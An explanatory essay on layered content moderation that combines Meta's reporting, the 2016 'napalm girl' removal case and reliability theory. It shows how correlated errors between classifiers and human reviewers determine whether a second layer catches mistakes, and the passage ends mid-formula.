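# Do human moderators and automated systems correct or compound each other's errors?

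## How moderation layers fit together and how their errors can combine

Content moderation is deciding which posts an online platform keeps, restricts or removes. On a small forum, one volunteer may do all of it, while large platforms divide it among several layers. A layer is any step that can flag, remove, keep or restore a post. Some layers are programs, such as classifiers and matching banks. Classifiers score how likely a post is to break a rule. Matching banks store content that the platform has already judged to break the rules, so that software can remove copies. Other layers are people, mainly paid reviewers and the staff who hear appeals.

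Platforms use programs to handle the volume of posts and people to judge the difficult ones. Between January and June 2025, Facebook removed about 23.8 million posts and other items in the European Union, and programs made 19.3 million of those removals, according to the *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which EU law requires Facebook's owner, Meta, to publish. Programs made more than 99% of the removals for spam but about 11% of those for violence and incitement, where a threat and a joke can use the same words.

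Every layer makes mistakes, and platforms add layers partly to catch them. Whether a second layer catches the first layer's mistakes depends on which posts reach it and what the two layers have in common.

### One post's route through a large platform

Suppose a user receives an abusive message containing an ethnic slur and posts a screenshot of it with the caption "This was in my inbox this morning. Nobody should have to read this." The platform bans the slur as an attack but lets people quote it to condemn it, so the rules permit the post.

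Programs check posts as users upload them. On Facebook, matching software compares text and images with material that Meta has already identified as violating its rules, and Meta typically removes anything identical or nearly identical. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an American digital-rights group, concluded from Meta's description that a matching bank like this stores hashes (compact digital fingerprints) of known images and does not detect new violations.

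Suppose nobody has added this screenshot to a matching bank, so a classifier scores it. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a separate enforcement system that acts on the classifier's prediction by deleting the post, demoting it (so fewer people see it) or sending it to reviewers. Thresholds determine which action follows a given score. To use invented numbers, the platform might remove posts scoring 0.95 or higher without review, send those between 0.70 and 0.95 to reviewers, and leave the rest alone. The slur raises the screenshot's score to 0.90, so it joins the review queue. If the platform had set the threshold for automatic removal at 0.85, the screenshot would have been removed without anyone looking at it.

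Meta moved its thresholds in this way in October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel. The Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2020 to review its content decisions, found that Meta had begun to remove posts from Israel and Gaza at lower confidence scores, which made violations less likely to stay up. PBS, in *Meta's oversight board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos*, quoted the Board's conclusion that the change also made Meta more likely to remove permitted posts.

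Software ranks posts for human review by the severity of the possible harm, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Users' reports also feed into this process, but a person does not necessarily read each one. Meta wrote in 2024 that when its technology can analyse a reported post, it automatically acts on the post or leaves it alone. On Tumblr, a person reviews every user report, according to *Digital Services Act*, a page by the site's owner, Automattic.

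A reviewer who opens the screenshot reads the caption and decides whether to remove the post. If she removes it, she also marks which rule it broke, and its author can appeal. A user whose report led to no action can also appeal. In the first half of 2025, authors filed 2.25 million complaints about removals of ordinary Facebook posts in the EU, and Meta restored 786,000 items after such complaints. Users who had reported content filed 1.94 million complaints about items that had stayed up, and Meta removed 190,000. The success rates were roughly 35% for authors and 10% for users who had reported content, but these are approximate because some outcomes belong to complaints from earlier periods.

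An appeal may not involve a person at all. Quartz's *Meta's Oversight Board says AI alone isn't enough* describes a case from the 2023 war in which Meta removed content and rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score. Even when a person does review the appeal, they may have no new information. *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that the European Commission has provisionally found that Meta makes it hard for EU users to explain why they disagree or provide supporting evidence, and that Meta denies breaching the law.

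Meta then uses reviewers' decisions to train its classifiers and to improve the lists of known violations behind its matching software. Before it launches a new tool of either kind, it runs the tool without letting it act, and reviewers judge what the tool would have done. After launch, it monitors appeals, and staff re-review list entries whose figures look abnormal. Because reviewers supply both the labels that train a classifier and the judgments that test it, the test will not catch a mistake that most reviewers share.

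Automated systems are taking over more of the reviewers' work at Meta, and language models already handle roughly half of the requests that once went to people, according to Financial Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) to switch to "AI-first enforcement" only where the new systems have consistently beaten the existing ones in all its tests. Users can still report content and appeal decisions, and people still make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account.

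### Wrongful removals and misses

A wrongful removal, or false positive, occurs when a platform takes down a permitted post, such as a screenshot of an abusive message shared to condemn the slur in it. A miss, or false negative, occurs when the platform leaves up a post that breaks the rules, such as the same message posted by its sender with the slur's spelling disguised.

When a platform moves a classifier's threshold to reduce one kind of error, it gets more of the other. *Automated Content Moderation*, a primer by Chowdhury, a former Facebook risk specialist, treats this as a choice that no platform can avoid. The same trade-off applies to matching software. Meta gives the example of a misleading picture about public health, a screenshot of that picture with a computer's menu bar across the top, and a third version in which two changed words make the headline true. With loose matching,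 the platform removes the true version along with the false one, but with strict matching it leaves the screenshot up.

Platforms publish more about the content they remove than about the violations they miss. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that in the second half of 2025 its automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of automated decisions were correct. Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that about one removal in ten was mistaken. Both accuracy figures cover only decisions to act on content, so a classifier that removed only the most blatant tenth of violations could score extremely well on either.

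### Five ways to arrange two layers

Large platforms combine their layers in several ways at once, and the arrangement fixes which mistakes the second layer has any chance of correcting.

A platform may let either layer remove a post on its own, as when automatic removal runs alongside reviewers who act on users' reports. The second layer can then catch violations the first missed, if it examines them, but it cannot restore posts the first removed. Wrongful removals therefore accumulate. If each layer removes one in a hundred permitted posts, together they remove between one and two in a hundred, depending on how often they remove the same ones.

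Requiring both layers to agree before a post is removed has the opposite effect. A reviewer who must confirm each removal can block the classifier's wrongful ones, but a violating post stays up if either layer misses it. Meta announced in January 2025 that language models would give "a second opinion on some content" (Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*). A second opinion protects permitted posts only if the platform leaves them up when the two opinions differ.

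In many moderation processes, a classifier selects the posts that human reviewers see, and the reviewers decide what happens to them. Reviewers can clear a permitted post that the classifier has flagged, such as the screenshot, but they cannot correct the classifier's misses, because they never see those posts. If a hundred posts break a rule and the classifier flags seventy, a reviewer who never makes a mistake still leaves thirty online. Better training for reviewers will not reduce that number, but giving missed posts another way to reach them might, for instance through users' reports or a random sample of unflagged posts. The digital-rights organisation EFF recommends that programs flag and prioritise posts while people interpret context and decide appeals. This division guards well against wrongful removals, but posts the classifier misses will stay online unless the platform adds another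 way for them to reach reviewers.

An automated system may also copy a human decision. A matching bank does this directly, and a classifier trained on reviewers' labels does it loosely. Facebook does something similar with legal complaints from users in the EU, where a person decides each new complaint and repeat submissions get the original decision. Copying reduces misses by extending a correct removal to duplicates that no reviewer has seen. It cannot correct a reviewer's mistake because it adds no new judgement of the post, so the correction has to come from a separate step. For this reason, the Oversight Board urged Meta in 2022 to reassess banked items that attract many successful appeals. Meta replied, in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, that it was in the early stages of testing this kind of reassessment.

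Human reviewers who hear appeals against automated removals can reverse wrongful ones, but only those that somebody contests. They can also correct a missed violation if a user reports the post and then disputes the platform's refusal to act. Meta reported an overturn rate for automation, the share of automated removals that it later reverses, of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025. For ordinary Facebook posts, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Meta cautions that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored," and a high rate in one language may reflect a poor classifier or speakers who appeal more readily.

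### Cancelling, overlapping and compounding errors

The way moderation layers are arranged determines which errors a second layer could correct, but how many it does correct depends on how the two layers' errors are related. The screenshot that scored 0.90 can illustrate three possibilities.

Suppose first that the reviewer reads the caption, recognises a complaint about abuse and keeps the post up, correcting the classifier's mistake. Errors cancel in the full sense when such corrections leave fewer wrong outcomes across all posts than either layer would alone. If the reviewers would have done just as well without the classifier, it has saved them work but has not reduced errors.

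Now suppose that the reviewer never learns the score and still removes the post. Her internal guidance accepts a quotation only if the author explicitly condemns it, and she decides that "Nobody should have to read this" is not explicit enough. The classifier learned from thousands of earlier decisions made under the same guidance. The guidance is therefore a common cause, meaning that both layers depend on it and it makes them fail together. Errors overlap when the layers fail on the same posts more often than they would if their errors were independent. The second layer then corrects fewer errors than we would expect from its error rate alone. A single joint failure does not prove overlap, because independent layers sometimes fail together by chance. The evidence is an excess of joint failures across many posts, which statisticians express as a covariance.

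Training data, like a written rule, can lead several layers to make the same error. Bernard describes classifiers at Sony PlayStation that scored friendly mentions of minority groups as likely discrimination, because those groups appeared so often in discriminatory contexts in the previously moderated posts used for training. He also reports tests by the computer scientist Kristina Gligoric and her colleagues in which language models failed to tell counterspeech from the speech it opposes in at least 15 to 20% of cases. Prompting the models to reason in steps lowered the error rate substantially. Without such prompting, a language model added behind an older classifier could misjudge the screenshot for the same reason the classifier did.

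In the last version, the reviewer would have kept the post up if she had judged it alone. But her screen shows "hate speech, 0.90" beside it, and she defers to the label and removes the post, an example of what psychologists call automation bias. The platform then adds the screenshot to its matching bank, and the software removes the copies that 3,000 people have shared in sympathy. The process has made 3,001 mistakes that the reviewer working alone would not have made. Errors compound in this way when one layer influences or copies another and the process produces more wrong outcomes than one layer alone would.

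Errors can overlap without any interaction between the layers, but they compound only when the layers interact. When either layer can remove a post, wrongful removals accumulate. This accumulation is neither overlap nor compounding, since the layers may operate independently and remove different posts.

### Who supplies the correct answer

To count errors, researchers need a reference judgement, meaning a decision they treat as correct. They usually take it from experts or a panel. The rules do not always settle which decision is right. Meta concedes in *Helping reviewers make the right calls* that two reviewers can judge the same post differently where its policies are "not sufficiently prescriptive".

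Even the final reviewers can disagree about whether earlier layers made an error. In December 2024, the day before the armed group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham took Damascus, a Facebook post carried a speech urging the group's fighters on. Religion Unplugged's *Oversight Board Urges Meta To Address Information Gaps After Syria Case* reports that Meta's systems removed the post within minutes under the rule on dangerous organisations, and that Meta upheld the removal on appeal. A majority of the Board thought the removal was wrong because people in a war zone needed the information, but the Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* records that a minority thought it was right. The Board was therefore split over whether the automatic layer and the appeal had both failed or both worked. The majority also wanted Meta to change the policy itself, so a layer could apply the existing rule faithfully and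 still reach what the majority regarded as the wrong result.

The reference judgements used to measure moderation errors also change over time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) estimated the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram, or how much of it users encounter, at 0.09 to 0.11%, up from 0.06 to 0.07%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which had altered how reviewers label the samples behind the estimate. It also said it was beginning to use AI tools for this measurement. If those tools make some of the same mistakes as the enforcement systems, the error count will omit those mistakes.

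## The removal of the "napalm girl" photograph in 2016

In 2016 Facebook repeatedly removed one of the best-known photographs of the Vietnam War from Norwegian accounts, then restored it. The better evidence points to human reviewers who followed their training, though many retellings blame an algorithm. The case therefore bears directly on whether a second layer of review would have caught the mistake.

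The photograph, *The Terror of War*, shows nine-year-old Kim Phuc running naked down a road on 8 June 1972, after napalm had burned off her clothes. The Associated Press (AP), the news agency that owns the picture, credits it to Nick Ut. The picture won a Pulitzer Prize in 1973.

### From Egeland's post to Facebook's reversal

In late August 2016 the Norwegian author Tom Egeland posted seven photographs that he said had changed the history of warfare, including "napalm girl". Facebook removed the picture for nudity and barred him from posting for 24 hours, according to KQED's *After Facebook Censored Iconic Photo, Norwegian Newspaper Pushed Back*. When Egeland reposted the image and criticised the decision, Facebook suspended him for three more days (Gillespie, 2018, *Custodians of the Internet*).

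Other Norwegians then posted the picture in protest, and Facebook kept deleting it. On Monday 5 September, Gunnar Stavrum, editor of the online newspaper Nettavisen, shared his own editorial about the affair with the photograph attached. Facebook deleted that too and banned him for 24 hours (The Local Norway, *Fury in Norway as Facebook blocks 'napalm girl' pic*, 2016). The chairman of the Association of Norwegian Editors and Norway's culture minister later complained in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that Facebook had also deleted the association's post sharing the same editorial (Stanghelle and Helleland, 2016).

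Aftenposten, Norway's largest newspaper, had meanwhile reported on Egeland's suspension and posted the photograph on its own Facebook page. On Wednesday 7 September, Facebook's Hamburg office e-mailed the paper, asking it to "either remove or pixelize" the photograph. Less than 24 hours later, before the editor-in-chief had replied, Facebook deleted the article and the photograph. The editor, Hansen (2016), responded with *#DearMark*, an open letter to Zuckerberg that filled the front page on Friday 9 September. He refused to remove the photograph and accused Facebook of writing rules that did not distinguish child pornography from a famous war photograph.

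Prime Minister Erna Solberg posted the photograph that same Friday. Facebook deleted her post after about three hours, while she was on a flight from Oslo to Trondheim, according to Müller-Helle's *Napalm Girl as Data Set*. A Facebook spokeswoman, quoted in The Guardian's *Facebook deletes Norwegian PM's post as 'napalm girl' row escalates* (2016), at first defended the removals. She conceded that the photograph was iconic but said it was "difficult to create a distinction" between one photograph of a nude child and another. Solberg reposted the picture with a black rectangle over it. Later that day Facebook reversed its decision, saying that the value of letting people share such a historically important image outweighed the value of removing it.

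Six weeks later, on 21 October, Facebook announced a broader change. In *Input From Community and Partners On Our Community Standards*, two of its vice-presidents, Kaplan and Osofsky (2016), promised that the company would start leaving up more posts that people considered newsworthy or important to the public, including some that broke Facebook's rules.

### Who removed the photograph

The day after the reversal, the American broadcaster NPR reported that a person had flagged Egeland's post and a person inside Facebook had deleted it. The report, published by Texas Public Radio as *With 'Napalm Girl,' Facebook Humans (Not Algorithms) Struggle To Be Editor* (2016), also cites Monika Bickert, then Facebook's head of policy, who said that people handled almost all content removals, with a few exceptions such as spam. Reuters later reported that a front-line reviewer made the first removal.

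The accounts are less consistent about how the post reached a reviewer. The Guardian wrote that a user "would have" reported it, which describes Facebook's usual procedure and may not describe this case. Gillespie concludes that a paid reviewer "almost certainly" removed the post but allows that software may have flagged it first. Facebook gave NPR no details of its internal process, so these accounts rest on reporting rather than a published record of the decision.

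The claim that an algorithm removed the photograph appeared early. In his open letter, Hansen objected to "algorithms encoded in your office in California". The WNYC Studios radio programme *On the Media* told listeners that the photograph had been "automatically taken down" and that Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, was blaming the automated system. But Reuters quoted Sandberg as telling Solberg that "screening millions of posts on a case-by-case basis every week is challenging", which is a complaint about human workload. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) again presented the removal as a problem of automatic moderation, and wrongly claimed that Facebook never restored the picture. Müller-Helle writes in a single article both that a filtering system "automatically deleted" the image and that content moderators deleted Egeland's post.

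Facebook reportedly already had human review, and its reviewers took the photograph down. Adding human review was therefore not the obvious remedy it would have been if software had removed the photograph unaided.

It is less clear how Facebook removed the many later copies. It might have added the photograph to a matching bank and let software delete duplicates. DW's *Facebook reverses 'napalm girl' decision* quotes a line from the company's reversal statement that seems to fit this explanation: "It will take some time to adjust these systems". But the statement also promised to adjust "review mechanisms", which could equally mean new instructions for reviewers in several countries, and Facebook did not say which it meant.

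The circumstantial evidence is mixed on whether people or software removed the photograph. NPR noted that Facebook had software for spotting possible child pornography, so automatic matching of a picture like this one was technically plausible. But Solberg's post stayed up for about three hours, and Facebook e-mailed Aftenposten before deleting its copy. Software that checks images at upload would normally have acted immediately and without e-mailing anyone, so those two removals look like human decisions. It is unclear from published accounts who or what removed the copies that ordinary users posted. Software could have applied the first reviewer's decision to them automatically, but nobody has documented this, and the case should not be cited as an example of compounding errors.

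### The rule that reviewers had learned

Seven weeks after the reversal, Reuters offered an explanation for the removals. According to *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform's Biggest Content Controversies* (Toh, 2016), two former Facebook employees said that trainers had used the photograph as an example of a post to remove. The trainers acknowledged its historical significance but said it broke the rules because it showed a naked child in distress, photographed without her consent.

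The claim comes from two unnamed people, and Facebook declined to comment on it. Gillespie goes further and writes that Facebook had "a specific policy on this specific image", but he quotes the same Reuters report, so his book does not independently confirm the training sessions. Facebook's own behaviour lends the claim support. On the morning of 9 September, its spokeswoman defended the rule and did not say that a reviewer had misapplied it. Fortune (2016) reports that the company later said its standards had compelled staff to remove the image. A single reviewer's mistake would also not explain two weeks of deletions across many accounts.

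If the former employees were right, reviewers who recognised the photograph and deleted it were doing their job as Facebook had defined it. Toh writes that Facebook interpreted its public standards in a much longer internal rulebook and trained front-line reviewers to use as little discretion as possible.

Whether the removal counts as an error depends on the standard used to judge it. Justin Osofsky, who ran Facebook's community operations, called it a "mistake" after the reversal, but an auditor checking the decision against the rulebook a week earlier would have marked it correct. A quality-control programme that judges decisions only against the rulebook cannot detect failures caused by the rulebook itself, however many decisions it samples.

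The rule was a common cause in the sense set out earlier, because it shaped the first reviewer's decision and would have shaped that of anyone else Facebook trained on it. If reviewers had relied only on their own judgment, some would probably have kept the photograph up and others would have removed it. The training made them agree on removal, a decision that Facebook's executives later rejected.

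### Would another layer have kept it up?

A second reviewer with the same training would very likely have removed Egeland's post too, since Facebook's trainers had told moderators how to handle this picture. Something close to a second review took place when staff in Hamburg considered Aftenposten's copy and asked the paper to remove or pixelate it. The spokeswoman who answered the press also defended the removals. Müller-Helle describes a moderator in the Philippines, in the 2018 documentary *The Cleaners*, who had no known connection with the Norwegian posts but deleted the same photograph under Facebook's rules against child pornography.

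The reviewer also had little reason to depart from the guidelines. According to Müller-Helle, moderators in the film checked around 25,000 images in a ten-hour day, or one every second and a half at most, and lost their jobs if more than 3% of their decisions were wrong. If supervisors judge decisions by the guidelines, keeping this photograph up counts as an error. A second reviewer under those conditions might still catch a colleague's misclick, but not a mistake in the guidelines.

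A classifier trained on these reviewers' decisions would have made the same mistake, because it would have learned to remove images of naked children. If this photograph was among its training examples, it would have been labelled "violating". New classifiers are also tested against reviewers' judgements, so an improved version would have removed the photograph more reliably. Studies comparing classifiers and annotators on large sets of posts, discussed below, find that classifiers inherit annotators' errors. A poor classifier might have given the picture a low score by accident, but a reviewer would have taken it down once a user reported it. A matching bank would have extended the decision to every copy, as Meta's later did with a cartoon about the Colombian police.

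The third possibility is a reviewer who has the same rule but is allowed to weigh historical importance. Such a reviewer could have reached a different decision, and the photograph's own history offers a precedent. In 1972 an AP editor rejected it because of the girl's frontal nudity. Horst Faas, who headed the photo department, came across the rejected picture only by chance when he went through the day's images again, according to Müller-Helle. He argued by telex with the New York office for an exception. Gillespie recounts that the two offices agreed to release the picture on condition that there was no close-up of the girl alone. The second look worked at the AP because Faas could argue for an exception and somebody in New York could grant one.

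Discretion would have helped only a reviewer who recognized the photograph's importance. Thomas Vinje, a lawyer who represented American internet companies in Europe, told NPR that anyone with basic knowledge knows the picture. He may be right about this one, but Hansen's letter raised the harder example of a future war in which children are the victims of barrel bombs or nerve gas. A new photograph from such a war would have no Pulitzer Prize or place in the history books, and a reviewer with only a few seconds to decide could easily miss its importance even if the rules allowed her to consider it.

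### The case for a uniform rule

Facebook had serious reasons for denying reviewers that freedom. It was receiving more than a million complaints a day, according to Toh, and sending them to teams in Dublin, Hyderabad, Austin and Menlo Park. If each reviewer decides which photographs of naked children are historically important, reviewers will make different decisions about the same photograph. Facebook told Vice that it had run a controlled comparison to test instructing reviewers to use their own judgement, and its rules still did not include that instruction.

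The subject matter strengthens the argument, because a wrongly retained image of a naked child can do grave harm and people who share such images have a strong incentive to claim a historical or educational purpose. Facebook also pointed out that the picture might count as child pornography in some countries, although Vinje thought it "unimaginable" that anyone at the company was legitimately worried about liability for this one. Gillespie, no apologist for the platforms, calls it a hard decision and notes that newspapers had agonised over the photograph too. Some readers wrote to newspapers in 1972 to call it obscene.

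The trainers' point about consent is the hardest to dismiss. Kim Phuc did not agree to the photograph, and *The Napalm Girl Standard*, an essay on non-consensual intimate images, describes the anxiety and shame she has attributed to it. By 2016 she nonetheless supported its publication. Her spokeswoman told the newspaper Dagsavisen that she was saddened by people who focused on the nudity instead of the picture's message. Her support settles the matter for this photograph and is, in my view, the strongest argument for restoring it. But few children in news pictures have a foundation to state their views publicly, and a reviewer cannot call them to ask.

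A uniform rule is also easier to correct when it turns out to be wrong, because the company can change it once for everyone. No single change would fix scattered misjudgements by thousands of reviewers. Until somebody changes the rule, however, all the reviewers fail on the same posts, and adding more of them does not help.

### A correction from outside the process

Facebook's ordinary process had almost no way to make that change. In 2016 users could appeal when Facebook acted against a whole profile or page, but not when it removed a single post. If a removal drew further complaints, regional managers could reconsider it, and if the controversy continued, it could reach a small group of senior executives in the United States. Toh names five of them, including Sandberg, Osofsky and Bickert. Bickert said that they "took a hard look" at the photograph and decided that it belonged on the site.

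Facebook's executives could overrule the policy, but its reviewers could not. When Egeland himself objected, Facebook extended his suspension. The executives took up the question after a national newspaper had put it on its front page and Facebook had deleted a prime minister's post. They corrected the error in response to this outside pressure.

That route also limits what the case can show about error rates. The public heard of this removal because the photograph was famous and the people who shared it were influential. Nobody outside Facebook knows how many other historical or newsworthy pictures its reviewers removed under the same rule, or how many exploitative images of children the rule rightly kept off the site. *Here's Why Facebook Removing That Vietnam War Photo Is So Important* (Ingram, 2016) mentions earlier removals of war images from Syria and Iraq, but an error rate can't be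 calculated from known removals without a total. The case shows that one rule can cause several human checks to fail, but not how often that happens or whether reviewers made more such errors than software would have.

The exception that followed let Facebook keep up posts that broke its rules. Kaplan and Osofsky admitted that deciding whether an image is newsworthy is "highly subjective", and they left open who would decide, promising only to work out "new tools and approaches to enforcement" with outside partners. According to Fortune's *Facebook Will Remove Fewer Pictures in Wake of Vietnam Photo Flap* (2016), Patrick Walker, who managed Facebook's media partnerships in Europe, told Norwegian editors in Oslo on 31 October that the company had also improved its escalation process so that controversial stories and images would surface more quickly. By 2019 the exception was in the preamble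 to Facebook's public rules. *Updating the Values That Inform Our Community Standards* (2019) allows some content that would otherwise break the rules "if it is newsworthy and in the public interest".

Faster escalation lets people who can make an exception to the rule review a disputed removal sooner, but only if somebody notices the dispute. A user who loses an equally important but unknown photograph, and has no newspaper to take up the complaint, may never reach those people.

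## The probability that two layers fail on the same post

A second reviewer with the same training as the first would very likely have removed the "napalm girl" photograph again. More generally, if a classifier and a reviewer each miss one violating post in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both, provided the reviewer does as well on the posts the classifier missed as on the rest. If she does worse on those posts, more get past both. Engineers who study safety-critical software and cancer screening have analyzed this problem.

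### The covariance formula

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied breast-cancer screening, in which a program marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a specialist decides whether to recall the patient. They wrote down the chance that the program and the specialist both overlook the signs of a cancer. The same formula applies to a classifier and a reviewer who overlook a violation:

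P(both fail) = P(machine fails) × P(human fails) + covariance

The product on the right is the joint failure rate if the two layers fail independently. The covariance corrects that rate for posts that are unusually hard, or unusually easy, for both layers.

Let m(x) be the chance that the machine fails on a post x, and h(x) the chance that the reviewer does. If neither decision influences the other, the chance that both fail on that post is m(x) × h(x). These chances vary from post to post, so the overall joint failure rate is the average of m(x) × h(x) across all posts.

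Each chance equals its average plus a deviation, so m(x) = M + a(x) and h(x) = H + b(x). Multiplying them gives four terms, which are M × H, M × b(x), H × a(x) and a(x) × b(x). The deviations average zero across all posts, so the two middle terms disappear when the product is averaged. The average product is therefore M × H plus the average of a(x) × b(x), which is the covariance. The covariance is positive when posts that are harder than average for one layer tend to be harder for the other too, and negative when they tend to be easier for the other.

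A finished classifier normally gives the same post the same score every time, so its chance of failing on that post is either 0 or 1. The formula still holds in this case. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) derives it for two programs whose behaviour is completely known, where the only uncertainty is which input comes next. For a group of similar posts, m is the share that the classifier misses.

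### Easy posts and hard posts

An example with invented numbers shows how large the correction can be. Of 10,000 posts that break a rule, 9,000 are easy to recognise and 1,000 are hard, perhaps because they use slang that few outsiders understand. A classifier and a reviewer each check every post without knowing the other's decision. Either can remove a post, so it stays up only if both miss it.

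The platform can pair the classifier with one of two reviewers. The generalist is good at easy posts and poor at hard ones. The specialist knows the slang but is more careless with obvious violations.

| Posts missed | Easy (9,000) | Hard (1,000) | All (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 360 (4%) | 600 (60%) | 960 (9.6%) |
| Generalist | 450 (5%) | 500 (50%) | 950 (9.5%) |
| Classifier and generalist both | 18 | 300 | 318 |
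| Specialist | 900 (10%) | 50 (5%) | 950 (9.5%) |
| Classifier and specialist both | 36 | 30 | 66 |

If the classifier's and the generalist's errors were independent, about 91 of the 10,000 posts would get past both layers (0.096 × 0.095 ≈ 0.0091). Instead, 318 do, because 300 of the hard posts get past both. The difference of 227 posts corresponds to a covariance of about 0.0227 between the two layers' errors.

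The specialist has the same overall error rate as the generalist, but only 66 posts get past both her and the classifier. That is fewer than expected if their errors were independent, so the covariance is negative. The generalist and the classifier together leave up nearly five times as many violations, a difference a platform would miss if it compared the two reviewers only on overall accuracy.

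The generalist is still worth having, because she removes 642 of the 960 posts that the classifier alone would leave up. That is 67% of the classifier's misses, whereas her overall error rate suggests that she should catch about 90%. She therefore corrects most of the classifier's misses, but she is more likely to make a mistake on those posts than on posts in general.

A more accurate classifier can make this pairing worse. Suppose engineers retrain it so that it misses 1% of easy posts but 70% of hard ones. Its overall miss rate falls from 9.6% to 7.9%. But the generalist was already catching nearly all the easy posts that the old version missed. With the new version, the two together leave up about 355 posts instead of 318.

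The joint failure rate also depends on the mix of posts. If the number of hard posts doubles to 2,000 out of 10,000, the classifier and the generalist leave up 616, although neither has become worse at either kind. Strigini and colleagues raise the same issue for screening, where researchers may test a system on X-rays that differ from those taken in a clinic. The problem is likely to be worse in moderation, because people who want to break the rules can learn which phrases get through and use them more often.

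Overall error rates therefore don't determine the joint failure rate. If one layer misses 960 posts and the other 950, the number missed by both could be anything from 0 to 950. Finding the actual number requires both layers to judge the same posts, as they did in the comparisons below.

### Why separately built programs fail together

The theory behind the example comes from software for systems such as aircraft and nuclear reactors. Engineers tried to protect these systems from programming mistakes by having several teams write versions of the same program without communicating. If the versions failed independently, two that each failed once in a thousand runs would fail together once in a million.

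The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of that assumption in 1986. They had 27 versions of a program written and ran each on a million test cases. As Littlewood and colleagues recount, the results decisively ruled out independence, because versions failed together much more often than independent failures would. Redundancy still helped, since groups of three programs that took the majority answer were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

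A model that Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had published the year before explains why isolating the teams was not enough. It gives each input a difficulty, θ(x), which is the chance that a team working in a certain way will write a program that fails on it. Two teams that work in the same way, without any contact, both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

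A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is implausible. Independent failures are therefore the best result two such teams can achieve. If the first program fails, that is evidence that the input was difficult, so the second is more likely to fail too, even though the first had no effect on it.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with a toy example of five inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two such programs failed independently, they would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but they actually do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. When one program fails, the other fails on the same input nearly two times in three.

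The model applies directly to a platform that adds a second reviewer of the same kind as the first. Two generalists from the earlier example, working separately, would leave up about 273 of the 10,000 violating posts, compared with 90 if their errors were independent.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between the two functions replaces the variance. A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so the specialist and the classifier could do better than independence predicts. This gives engineers a reason to make teams work differently, for instance by requiring different programming languages or testing methods, instead of relying on them to make different mistakes on their own.

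A classifier and a person differ more than two teams of programmers do, which gives some reason to hope that their errors overlap less. But in the example, the classifier and the generalist together leave up more violations than two generalists would, because the classifier's misses are concentrated in the hard posts even more than the generalist's are. Littlewood and colleagues warned that nobody could yet justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They reported one from experimental data, but called that case "rather a contrived one".

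### Shared rules and hidden differences

In these models, a post's difficulty depends on how the layers were made as well as on the post itself. The photograph of Kim Phuc was easy to recognise, but the training Facebook's reviewers had reportedly received made it very hard to judge correctly by the standard that executives later adopted. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, treat shared "mental blind spots" in the same way. If two teams learned from the same kind of school or the same reference books, certain inputs will be difficult for both, even if they work in isolation.

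They also show that a common influence can add a second covariance. Suppose a platform is drafting guidance on quoted slurs for both its reviewers and the people who label its training data. The guidance is equally likely to turn out clear or muddled. For one post, each layer has a 10% chance of error if the guidance is clear and a 50% chance if it is muddled. Each layer's average chance of error is 30%, so if their errors were independent, both would fail 9% of the time. Instead, both fail 1% of the time with clear guidance and 25% with muddled guidance, an average of 13%. The extra four percentage points arise because the same guidance affects both layers, and not from differences between posts, since the example has only one.

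Salako and Strigini's full formula therefore has three parts:

P(both fail) = product of the average failure rates + covariance between the difficulties + average covariance from common influences

For two development processes that are otherwise identical, they prove that replacing a shared influence with two separate ones of the same quality never increases the expected rate of joint failure. Moderators and classifiers usually have to apply the same rule, but a platform could collect training labels and test labels from separate groups of people. The theorem does not imply that the layers should always be isolated. Removing a shared test without replacing it could make both layers worse, and correcting a mistake in a shared specification can improve both.

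Sorting posts into "easy" and "hard" can also hide some of the overlap. The 318 figure assumes that the classifier and the generalist fail independently within each group. Suppose the hard group consists of 500 very hard posts and 500 moderately hard ones. The classifier misses 90% of the very hard posts and 30% of the others, and the generalist misses 80% and 20%. Their average miss rates for the hard group are still 60% and 50%, but the number of hard posts that both miss rises from 300 to 390, and the total rises from 318 to 408.

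Littlewood and colleagues separate the covariance between groups from the covariance within groups, and expect the covariance within groups to be positive in most cases too. An analyst who knows only each layer's error rate by language or type of violation will therefore tend to underestimate how often the layers fail together.

### Why overlap helps one arrangement and hurts another

So far, a shared failure has meant a violation that stayed up. For permitted posts, the effect of overlapping errors depends on how the platform combines the layers' decisions.

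Suppose the classifier would wrongly remove 2% of permitted posts and the reviewer 3%. If either may remove a post and their errors are independent, the platform wrongly removes 4.94%. If both must agree, it removes only 0.06%, the product of 2% and 3%. Now suppose both make the same mistake on 1% of permitted posts, perhaps because both tend to mistake quoted slurs for abuse. When either may remove a post, the wrongful removal rate falls to 4%, because more of the mistakes fall on the same posts. When both must agree, the rate rises from 0.06% to 1%, almost seventeen times as high.

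The covariance has the same size in both cases but the opposite sign. With A and B as the two layers' error rates:

P(both err) = A × B + covariance

P(at least one errs) = A + B − A × B − covariance

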